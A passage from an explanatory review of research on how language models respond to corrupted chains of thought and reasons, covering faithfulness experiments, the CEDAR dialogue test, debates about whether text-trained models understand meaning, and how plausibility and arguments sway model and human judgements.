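The rates for carrying an error forward are more reliable. The two people agreed in every case on whether the error had been carried forward, and their verdict matched the published label 96 per cent of the time. The rates are least reliable on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, the people found that Gemma had carried the error forward in 24 per cent of cases, compared with 44 per cent according to the published labels. Even 24 per cent is higher than the rates on MMLU (15 per cent) and GSM8K (0 per cent).

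Models carried errors forward more often on harder problems. With the same kind of numerical error, Gemma carried the error forward in 3.9 per cent of cases on GSM8K but in 64.5 per cent on multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu conclude that the written chain has little influence on easy problems, which the model can solve without it, and a strong influence on hard ones. Difficulty may also matter because a model that struggles with a calculation is less able to notice that someone has changed it.

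### Recovery in larger models and reasoning models

Aravindan and Kejriwal tested 13 models on GSM8K, with 100 problems for each of five kinds of change. A false equation did the most damage, and small models suffered much more than large ones:

| Model | Accuracy after a correct beginning | Accuracy after a false equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
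| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

With only 100 problems, differences of a few points between the large models could be chance. The false equations were also easy to detect. A model can reject one of them, 9 × 4 = 15, without following the rest of the argument. The invalid step about Leah's chocolates is harder to catch because her sister did have 10 more, but that fact doesn't help answer the question.

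The other four changes had smaller effects, with average losses between 0.4 and 8.6 points, but they are weaker tests of whether models respond to logic. The largest loss came from changing the units, for example from hours to seconds. This leaves the mathematics valid, and some of the questions don't specify a unit for the answer. The smallest came from adding irrelevant remarks. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's printed example of this change, the partial solution still contains the final answer, so the model only has to repeat it.

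Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains before answering, also recover well. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine such models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 competition maths problems that all nine could solve, plus smaller sets of science and logic problems. They interrupted each model's own chain at five points and made one of seven changes, then had the model continue eight times. The changes included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, random characters and a paraphrase of the chain so far. A model counted as recovering if at least five of the eight continuations gave the correct answer.

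Recovery was nearly perfect in most cases and weakest in the smallest model. High recovery was more likely because the test used problems that every model had already solved. The question also stayed in the prompt, so a model could ignore the damaged chain and start again.

A wrong step changed the models' chains of reasoning, even though it made no apparent difference to their accuracy. In the published comparison, eight of the nine models wrote chains that were 9 to 32 per cent longer than the originals, and the ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote chains almost five times as long. The models also wrote more sentences expressing doubt, often beginning with "Wait", but returned to normal within about five sentences.

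Von Recum and colleagues consider these expressions of doubt central to recovery. To test this, they added "Wait" after each change in the logic problems. This raised the recovery rate by up to 20.5 points when the change was the start of an unrelated chain, but by less than one point when it was a wrong step. The evidence that doubt helps is therefore much stronger for distractions than for reasoning errors, though there was little room for improvement if the models already corrected most wrong steps.

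The paraphrase, which kept the meaning but removed most expressions of doubt, lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. It also made the chains shorter in seven of the nine models. The drop in accuracy looks like the failure CEDAR was meant to detect, in which a model responds more to the form of a reason than to its logic. But the comparison is uneven, because the paraphrase rewrote the whole chain up to that point, while the other changes affected only one step.

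### Measuring the lead of the correct answer

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a measure that can detect smaller effects than accuracy can. Before a model converts its output into probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Ye and colleagues look at how far the correct answer is ahead of its closest rival:

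margin = (highest logit of a correct token − highest logit of a wrong token) / S

S is the typical spread of the model's logits, which makes different models easier to compare. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, so the margin is closely related to the scores in CEDAR. The final measure is the percentage of the margin that disappears when the chain is damaged:

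loss of margin = 100 × (margin after clean chain − margin after corrupted chain) / |margin after clean chain|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the loss is −50. When the correct answer starts in the lead, a loss above 100 means a wrong answer has overtaken it.

The researchers damaged one step and deleted all later steps. They discarded a damaged step if it differed from the original by more than two tokens or if the model assigned it a much lower probability. CEDAR has no such filter against awkward English. The researchers used 100 problems per task, including GSM8K and PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures. In one puzzle, they changed "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus".

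| Model | Loss of margin on PrOntoQA | Loss of margin on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −52.5 | 61.5 |

All three models answered at least 99 per cent of these problems correctly with the clean chain, so their accuracy does not reveal these differences. Gemma's negative score means that the correct answer's lead grew after the chain was damaged. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had computed the answer independently of the chain and that the chain interfered.

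Another possible cause is the wording of the corruption. If the correct answer to a puzzle is "False", as in the published example, a sentence starting with "No" might make that answer more probable even in a model that doesn't respond to the argument's logic. Separating the results by correct answer would test this.

Deleting the later steps also makes the scores harder to interpret. In GSM8K, the last step usually calculates the answer, so losing it could account for much of the fall in the margin even if the false step had no effect. Ye and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that a small loss may only mean the earlier steps were already sufficient. Comparing the corrupted chain with a clean one cut off at the same point would show how much of the loss comes from the corruption.

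### When the chain states its own answer

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) kept the whole chain in place and corrupted one third of it at a time by swapping arithmetic operations and increasing numbers by one. The chains came from GSM8K and ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", so corrupting the last third could also change the stated answer.

Garcia then removed the answer line and repeated the test. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters:

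| Part of the chain corrupted | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| First third | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Middle third | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Last third | 0.21 | 0.92 |

The model mostly took its answer from the answer line at the end of the chain, not from the last reasoning steps. Corrupting the last third of the chain cut accuracy by 0.76 with the answer line in place, but by only 0.04 without it. Without the line, corrupting the middle third did slightly more harm than corrupting the last third.

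Corrupting the start of a chain can also lower accuracy more than corrupting the end. Garcia wrote 60 problems whose chains had no answer line and introduced the important quantities at the start. Corrupting the first third of these chains lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-mini from 0.80 to 0.03, while corrupting the last third lowered it only to 0.70. When Garcia added a correct answer line to these chains, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B rose from 0.17 to 0.57.

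A further experiment combined correct and corrupted reasoning with correct and wrong answer lines, using 300 problems for each combination. Qwen 2.5-3B had these accuracies:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Corrupted reasoning | 0.95 | 0.02 |

When the answer line was correct (first column), corrupting the reasoning changed accuracy by only 0.05. When the answer line was wrong (second column), correct reasoning raised accuracy by 0.38, so the model used the reasoning in many of the cases where it conflicted with the answer line. Garcia's conclusion that the quality of the reasoning has far less effect than the answer line therefore holds for the first column but not the second.

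Garcia tested more models on chains with correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. The table shows how often they repeated the wrong answer:

| Model | Share of wrong answers repeated |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.48 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 0.01 |

The first three models were given a version with a more strongly worded wrong ending, so size does not explain all of the differences. With the same wording, larger models in the same family still repeated the wrong answer less often. On the ordinary version, Qwen 2.5-7B did so in 59 per cent of cases, the 14B model in 6 per cent and the 32B model in 1 per cent.

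The 32B model also benefited from the chain. It solved 30 per cent of the problems from the question alone and 94 per cent when it was given correct reasoning with a wrong conclusion, so it must have used the reasoning and disregarded the conclusion.

The position of the wrong answer also mattered. When Garcia moved it from the end of the chain to a heading before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B repeated it in only 2 per cent of cases. Models also repeated wrong answers inserted into their own reasoning. When Garcia changed the ending of chains that Qwen 2.5-3B had written, it repeated the wrong answer in 69 per cent of cases. Training to follow instructions is not the main cause, because a version of Qwen 2.5-7B without that training repeated the wrong answer in 90 per cent of cases. It is still unclear whether the models fail to check the reasoning or treat the last line as the answer they are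 supposed to report.

Corrupting a finished chain also tests only how a model reads the steps, so a small effect doesn't rule out that they contributed to the answer as the model wrote them. Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after each step of its own reasoning and asked for the answer. Its accuracy was 0.02 after the first step, 0.27 after the third and 0.56 after the complete chain. The model rarely answered correctly at the start, so writing the steps probably did contribute to the answer.

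Removing the answer line can itself change a model's answers. In one version, Garcia replaced it with a sentence about verifying the computation, and Qwen 2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of 94 of its 100 answers. A more neutral sentence removed most of this effect, but the model's accuracy on undamaged chains was still only 0.27, compared with 0.61 with the answer line. Garcia therefore looked separately at the 76 problems that the model solved in both formats. On these, corrupting the last third of the chain lowered accuracy by 0.97 with the answer line and by 0.11 without it. This supports the main finding, but the 76 problems are a selected group that the model could already solve without the line.

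Garcia presents the work as a re-examination of Lanham and colleagues' method, but the two designs differ. Lanham and colleagues deleted everything after the mistake, so the model had to write its own conclusion instead of copying the original. Garcia's design keeps the original answer line when the damage is in the first two thirds of the reasoning. This helps explain why early errors had almost no effect in Garcia's test, whereas Jia and Mu, who also deleted the later steps, found that models carried early errors forward more often than late ones (33.5 against 22.5 per cent).

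### Three controls for corrupted chains

Garcia recommends three controls for any study of this kind:

| Control | What the tester does | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Measures accuracy without the chain and checks that the chain clearly improves it | Problems that the model can solve without the chain |
| Format | Records where the chain states the final answer | Mistaking a copied answer for a result of the reasoning |
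| All positions | Corrupts the beginning, middle and end separately | Drawing conclusions about the whole chain from one position |

Garcia also advises repeating the test with the answer removed if it always appears in the same place. These controls matter most for models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. At 32 billion, corrupting any part of a chain without an answer line changed accuracy by at most 0.02, and Garcia did not test larger models.

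The question-only control serves the same purpose as scoring a dialogue response without an explanation. It would exclude ARC Easy from the experiments by Lanham and colleagues, because accuracy there was 96 per cent with or without a chain. The low score of 0.07 on that test therefore doesn't show that the model's answers would be independent of its reasoning on problems it couldn't solve without reasoning.

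The control can also exclude too much. On LogiQA, the chain raised accuracy by only one point, yet mistakes in it changed the answer fairly often. A chain can change many answers without improving accuracy if it corrects about as many as it makes wrong. A tester can detect this by comparing the answers to each question with and without the chain, as well as overall accuracy.

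## What sensitivity and insensitivity show about understanding

Zhou and colleagues measured probabilities but drew a conclusion about understanding. In the first version of the CEDAR paper, they wrote that models which struggle to tell plausible causes from implausible ones are not comprehending why a response makes sense. Reaching that conclusion from the scores takes two inferences, and concluding that a model which passes the test does understand takes another. Each inference needs a premise that can't come from the scores.

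| From | To | Extra premise |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities don't change | The model doesn't use the reason | The corruption removed information that matters for the response, and the score can register the effect |
| The model doesn't use the reason | The model doesn't understand the reason | A model that understood the reason would use it in this task |
| The probabilities change | The model understands the reason | Only the validity of the reason could have caused the change, and responding to validity amounts to understanding |

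The safest inference is that a model didn't use a reason if corrupting it leaves the output probabilities unchanged. This inference still fails if a competent reader would make the same prediction after the corruption, as often happens with swapping, or if the model recovers the original reason from the corrupted text. Even a correct inference shows only that the model didn't use the sentence the tester added, since the dialogue history may already supply the reason.

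### Causal direction, polarity and relevance

Using a reason involves several abilities, and each logical corruption bears mainly on one of them:

| What the model has to track | In the house dialogue | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Causal direction | The buyer made Casey happy, not the other way round | Swapped |
| Polarity | The explanation affirms the link and doesn't deny it | Negated |
| Relevance | Finding a buyer bears on this reply, and being in a house doesn't | Incorrect |

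A model can be sensitive to one kind of corruption without being sensitive to the others. In the first version's inference probing, DialoGPT responded to negation much more than to swapped or incorrect explanations. An average over the three corruptions therefore can't show whether the model understood the reasons in general.

Swapping is also an imperfect test of causal direction, because it changes which event comes first in the sentence as well as which one is the cause. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) tested models on stories that mention events either in causal order or in reverse, and found that the models relied on the order of mention to judge what caused what. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) reports that some models did significantly worse when a text named the effect before the cause, especially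 if the text had no explicit causal wording.

A tester can use the word "because" to check whether a model responds to the direction of causation or only to the order of the clauses. "I am so happy because I found a buyer" makes the same causal claim as CEDAR's valid explanation, with the clauses in reverse order. A model that responds to causation should therefore treat it like the valid explanation. A model that responds only to order should instead treat "I found a buyer because I am so happy" like the valid explanation, since that sentence keeps the original order but swaps cause and effect.

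The experiment with stories also gives a reason to doubt that failing to use information means failing to understand it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or adding worked examples did not significantly help on the reversed stories. Accuracy improved when the researchers extracted a graph of which event caused which and answered the questions from the graph alone. The models could recover at least some of the causal structure, but did not rely on it when they answered from the story.

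### The case for reading failure as lack of understanding

The pattern in CEDAR's results suggests a lack of understanding. Most of the models easily detected broken grammar but usually missed broken logic, as expected of a system that has learned what sentences look like but not what they mean. Zhou and colleagues drew here on *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), which argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

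Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Intents concern things outside language, such as a house or a sale, and text alone doesn't show what its words refer to.

Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. Two stranded English speakers exchange messages over the cable, and the octopus learns to predict their replies without ever seeing what they are talking about. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. The deception works for small talk, and may even work when the other speaker sends a message about how to build a coconut catapult. The octopus has never linked the word "coconut" to an object and couldn't build the catapult, but the speaker may accept a stock reply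 such as "Cool idea, great job!" The octopus fails when the speaker is facing an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, because a useful answer depends on knowing what the words refer to. When Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

An octopus could also learn to send "I'm so happy" after a message about a buyer, so a fitting reply is weak evidence of understanding. The octopus argument gives less support to the conclusion drawn from CEDAR, for two reasons.

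A low score on CEDAR doesn't support Bender and Koller's argument, for two reasons. First, if the argument is right, a model trained only on text would lack understanding even with perfect pair accuracy, so the argument doesn't depend on any test score. Second, the ability CEDAR tests may be learnable from text. Bender and Koller concede that a system could perhaps learn abstract relations within language, such as graphs of how the parts of a sentence depend on each other. People also often write about whether those who find a buyer tend to be happy.

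The argument also applies to fewer models than it did in 2020. Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training data include more than text, such as photographs or labels for how two texts are related. Developers now train many chatbots on images, human ratings and problems with checkable answers.

### Can a model learn logical relations from text?

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that in one idealised case a language model's probabilities can be used to work out whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. The proof assumes that the model has learned the probabilities of its training text perfectly, and that the writers of that text follow Grice's principles, which include not saying what is already obvious.

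After "I have two cats", such a writer would not add "I don't have a cat", which is a contradiction, or "I have a cat", which is redundant. "One is orange" is fine because it is consistent and new. For two sentences x and y, the test is

score = log p(x, y) − log p(x, end) − log p(y, y) + log p(y, end)

where "end" means that the text stops there. The first two terms roughly measure how probable y is after x, and the last two subtract how probable y is after itself. A score near zero means that saying y after x is as redundant as saying y twice, so x entails y.

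In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried this on real models from six families, including GPT-2 and Llama-2. The score separated entailed sentences from others well above chance on four general collections of sentence pairs, and better language models generally gave better separation. But entailed sentences scored higher than the rest, whereas the theory predicted they would score lower. For sentences built around "and" and "or", the predicted direction worked better.

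The likely cause is that people repeat themselves more than the theory predicts. In six kinds of text, from books to restaurant reviews, between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences followed logically from the five before them. Under the theory, the share should be at most about 0.005 per cent. Merrill and colleagues suggest that people who are explaining something often state what already follows from what they have said.

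This is evidence that probabilities learned from text contain information about logical relations. It is also a problem for any test that fixes in advance which probability should be higher. CEDAR's valid explanation ends with "I am so happy", and the response repeats this. A model of people who avoid repetition would give that response a lower probability, and a model of people who spell things out would give it a higher one, whether or not the model can tell a good reason from a bad one.

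### Validity as a by-product

*On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) raises a different objection, about base models, which have been trained only to continue text and not to follow instructions. Their training rewards logical text only where it is the most probable continuation. The paper compares testing such a model's reasoning to testing a tumour classifier on whether it can tell a patient's sex. If the classifier does worse at this with older patients, nobody should conclude that this type of program is biased at recognising sex, because nobody trained it to do that.

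Their main example combines two copying mechanisms that earlier researchers had found inside language models. One picks out the name that has appeared only once so far. The other, called an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of a word and copies whatever came after it. Suppose a model has only these two mechanisms and has to continue each set of premises after the word "Therefore":

| Premises | Name that appears once | Copied conclusion | Valid? |
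|---|---|---|---|
| If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. | Sam | Sam made dinner | Yes |
| Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. Ann did not have lunch. | Sam | Sam made dinner | Yes |
| If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. | Ann | Ann had lunch | No |
| Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. | Ann | Ann had lunch | No |

The first row is modus ponens, which CEDAR's valid explanations resemble, and the third is affirming the consequent, which its swapped explanations resemble. A tester who saw only the first two rows might credit the model with logic, while one who saw only the last two might call it prone to fallacies. Chan and colleagues reject both descriptions, since the model does the same thing in every row and was never trying to reach a valid conclusion.

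They then tested 13 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 7,600 prompts in the form of the first row and 7,600 in the form of the third. Most of the models copied the conclusion for most prompts of both kinds. A few did so less often, notably a small Gemma 3 model on the invalid form, but these models had mostly garbled the copy, for example by writing "Ann had dinner", rather than responding to the fallacy.

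This fits the copying account but doesn't establish it. Chan and colleagues did not examine the internals of the 13 models, and people also commit this fallacy, so a model could have learned it from human arguments. They also recorded only the most probable continuation. A model might give the copied conclusion a probability of 0.9 after valid premises and 0.5 after invalid ones, and the recorded continuation would be the same in both cases. Comparing the probabilities, as CEDAR does, would reveal the difference.

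Developers now select high-quality training text, but Chan and colleagues argue that learning to continue it is not the same as learning to be correct, because good textbooks contain wrong answers on purpose. A book may present a tempting answer and then explain the mistake, so a base model that continues a question with "C. The answer is incorrect because…" has imitated such a book well. In one large training collection, they found passages demonstrating a common error in applying supply and demand. By contrast, the examples used to train a model to follow instructions are meant to show only successful answers.

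The textbook example shows that a base model's wrong answer isn't always a failed attempt at a right one, but it doesn't show that validity is always a by-product when the model is right. After a passage by a careful writer, the most probable next sentence is usually valid, and a model needs some way of tracking validity to predict such sentences reliably.

CEDAR's dialogue models are similar to those Chan and colleagues describe. DialoGPT learned from Reddit, where people often give poor reasons for what they say, and its training did not penalise it for predicting them. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence that it could not tell good reasons from bad ones. They are even weaker evidence about current chatbots, because Chan and colleagues also argue that findings from base models don't automatically carry over to models trained to answer correctly.

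### What can hide an ability

Psychologists distinguish between a person's underlying ability (competence) and what they do on a particular occasion (performance). A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves, and a student who doesn't may pass by cheating. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) complain that AI researchers usually apply this distinction to a model's successes but not its failures. They look for tricks that could explain the successes but treat the failures as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

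A language model's ability can stay hidden because a test demands an unrelated skill, the model has too little computation available, or one of its internal mechanisms interferes with another. All three could apply to CEDAR, since its explanations are in clumsy English, its models had no chance to write out intermediate steps, and tendencies such as copying could have outweighed any sensitivity to causes.

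Too little computation can affect likelihood scores directly. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before giving an output. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars but "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model gave "jars" the higher log-likelihood after few repetitions and "glow sticks" the higher one after more, so a tester who allowed only a few would have recorded a failure.

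These possibilities can be used to excuse any bad result, so a researcher who offers one as a defence should remove the obstacle and check whether the score rises. Zhou and colleagues made the format familiar to BART-base by training it on valid explanations, but the model's accuracy against logical corruptions stayed far below that of people.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a model's success because its method isn't human. They judge the method by whether it is general. A program can add if it has learned a procedure that works for new numbers, even an unfamiliar one, but not if it only looks up memorised sums. By this standard, the copying mechanisms in the example about Ann and Sam don't amount to logical competence, because they give the wrong conclusion when the second premise changes.

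### Likelihoods and direct questions

CEDAR's comparison between people and models was uneven. People saw two versions and chose the one that made more sense, but the test inferred the models' preferences from probabilities instead of asking them the same question.

Conditions like these can determine the outcome. Millière and Rathkopf cite a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had received none. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

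Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two ways of testing a model. After "The keys to the cabinet", a tester can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are". The tester can also quote the same words in a question and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own probabilities perfectly would give the same result both times.

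They tested three Flan-T5 models and three from the GPT-3 family on four tasks, with three wordings of each question:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Predict the last word | A butterfly is a flying insect with four large… |
| Choose the more plausible word | The archer released the "arrow" or "interview" |
| Judge the grammar of a single sentence | Every child has studied |
| Choose the more grammatical of two sentences | Every child "has" or "have" studied |

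The two methods gave different results, and measuring probabilities directly was nearly always at least as accurate as asking the model. They agreed less as the task and the wording of the question moved further from plain word prediction. Questions about grammar worked better when the model saw both sentences side by side, as CEDAR's human judges did. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about base models, which may give the right completion a higher probability even when they can't answer a false-belief test in the required format.

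The models of 2021 probably would not have done better on CEDAR if they had been asked direct questions. DialoGPT was trained to chat, and a question about which of two explanations made more sense would have been harder for it than assigning probabilities. Direct questions may well be the fairer test for current models, whose training rewards correct answers. Even in Hu and Levy's study, the two strongest GPT models did relatively well with one form of question on the task about plausible words.

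Probabilities also may not be the true measure of what a model knows about reasons. Ungrammatical sentences are rare in ordinary text, so a model's probabilities should reflect grammar, but bad reasons are common. Someone can judge that a reason is bad and still expect a person to give it. Asking whether the reason is valid separates these two judgements, while a likelihood score mixes them.

### Validity and plausibility

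When asked directly, models trained to follow instructions can judge validity fairly well, but how plausible the conclusion is influences their verdicts. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. One of them was "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Some dogs are cats." This argument is valid if there are any canines, although its conclusion is false in the real world. In the opposite case, an argument starts from "No dogs are cats" and "No canines are cats" and concludes that some dogs are canines, which is true but doesn't follow from the premises.

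When the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models answered "valid" or "invalid" straight away, they were right 81 to 91 per cent of the time. The older Qwen-2.5 models scored 76 to 82 per cent. Always answering "invalid" would have scored about 58. When the models wrote a chain of thought first, all ten scored above 89 per cent. The errors in direct answers depended heavily on whether the conclusion was true:

| Model and method | Valid, true conclusion | Valid, false conclusion | Invalid, true conclusion | Invalid, false conclusion |
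|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B, direct answer | 100% | 29% | 81% | 93% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, chain of thought | 96% | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| Gemma-3 27B, direct answer | 99% | 75% | 82% | 94% |
| Gemma-3 27B, chain of thought | 100% | 99% | 94% | 97% |

A model that judged only whether the conclusion was true would score zero in the two middle columns. Both models scored much higher, so they responded to logical form as well as plausibility. The gains from writing out the steps show that a model can often find the right answer even when its direct answer is wrong. This is evidence against the view, which Hu and Levy attribute to the linguist Roni Katzir, that extra time doesn't help a language model and that its errors therefore directly reflect its competence.

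Bertolazzi and colleagues also measured the average difference in internal activity between statements a model called true and those it called false. Adding or subtracting this difference while the model judged whether an argument was valid could reverse its answer. The model's judgements of truth and validity therefore depend partly on the same internal processes. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that this overlap comes from the training text, in which valid arguments usually have true premises, but they did not test the idea.

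CEDAR can't detect this confusion because its valid explanations are by definition ones that people found plausible. A model that responded only to plausibility could pass. To distinguish plausibility from validity, a tester would need odd reasons from which the response follows. "Casey is happy whenever it rains, and it is raining" is a strange thing to say about a house sale, but it guarantees that Casey is happy. "Casey has wanted to move for years" is a more natural reason but doesn't guarantee that Casey is happy. A model that gave "I'm so happy" a higher probability after the second sentence might be good at predicting how people feel but poor at recognizing what follows logically.

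### How reasons affect human judges

People also tend to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, so human judgement is not a pure measure of validity. Nor is it a fixed measure of plausibility, because reading a reason for a claim changes how plausible people find that claim.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, half of them from SocialIQA, the source of some of CEDAR's dialogues. For each question, they chose the correct answer and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write an argument for and an argument against each. People and 17 language models then rated how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows how far the arguments moved the average rating on SocialIQA:

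| Raters | Correct answer, argument for | Correct answer, argument against | Wrong answer, argument for | Wrong answer, argument against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.26 | −1.39 | +0.47 | −0.49 |
| OpenAI models | +0.26 | −1.70 | +0.88 | −0.74 |
| Other models | +0.42 | −1.09 | +0.82 | −0.45 |

The arguments only described circumstances that might hold and gave no new evidence about the situation. Yet an argument against a correct answer lowered its score by more than a full point with every group.

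Most surprisingly, people rated correct answers lower after reading an argument for them. On the other half of the questions, the average rating also fell, by 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that an argument for something obvious makes readers suspect it is less certain than they had thought. Some of the fall may have another cause, since the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. On SocialIQA, the overall effect of supportive arguments on people's ratings was not quite statistically significant.

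CEDAR's judges read each explanation before deciding whether it was plausible, so the explanation may have persuaded some of them. The effect was probably smaller than in this experiment, because a stiff sentence from T5 is less persuasive than a paragraph by GPT-4o. If a good reason can make people less sure of an obvious conclusion, as the result for correct answers suggests, then a model that assigns a lower probability to an obvious reply after a valid explanation may be reacting as people do. Testers could check this by having people rate each reply with and without its explanation.
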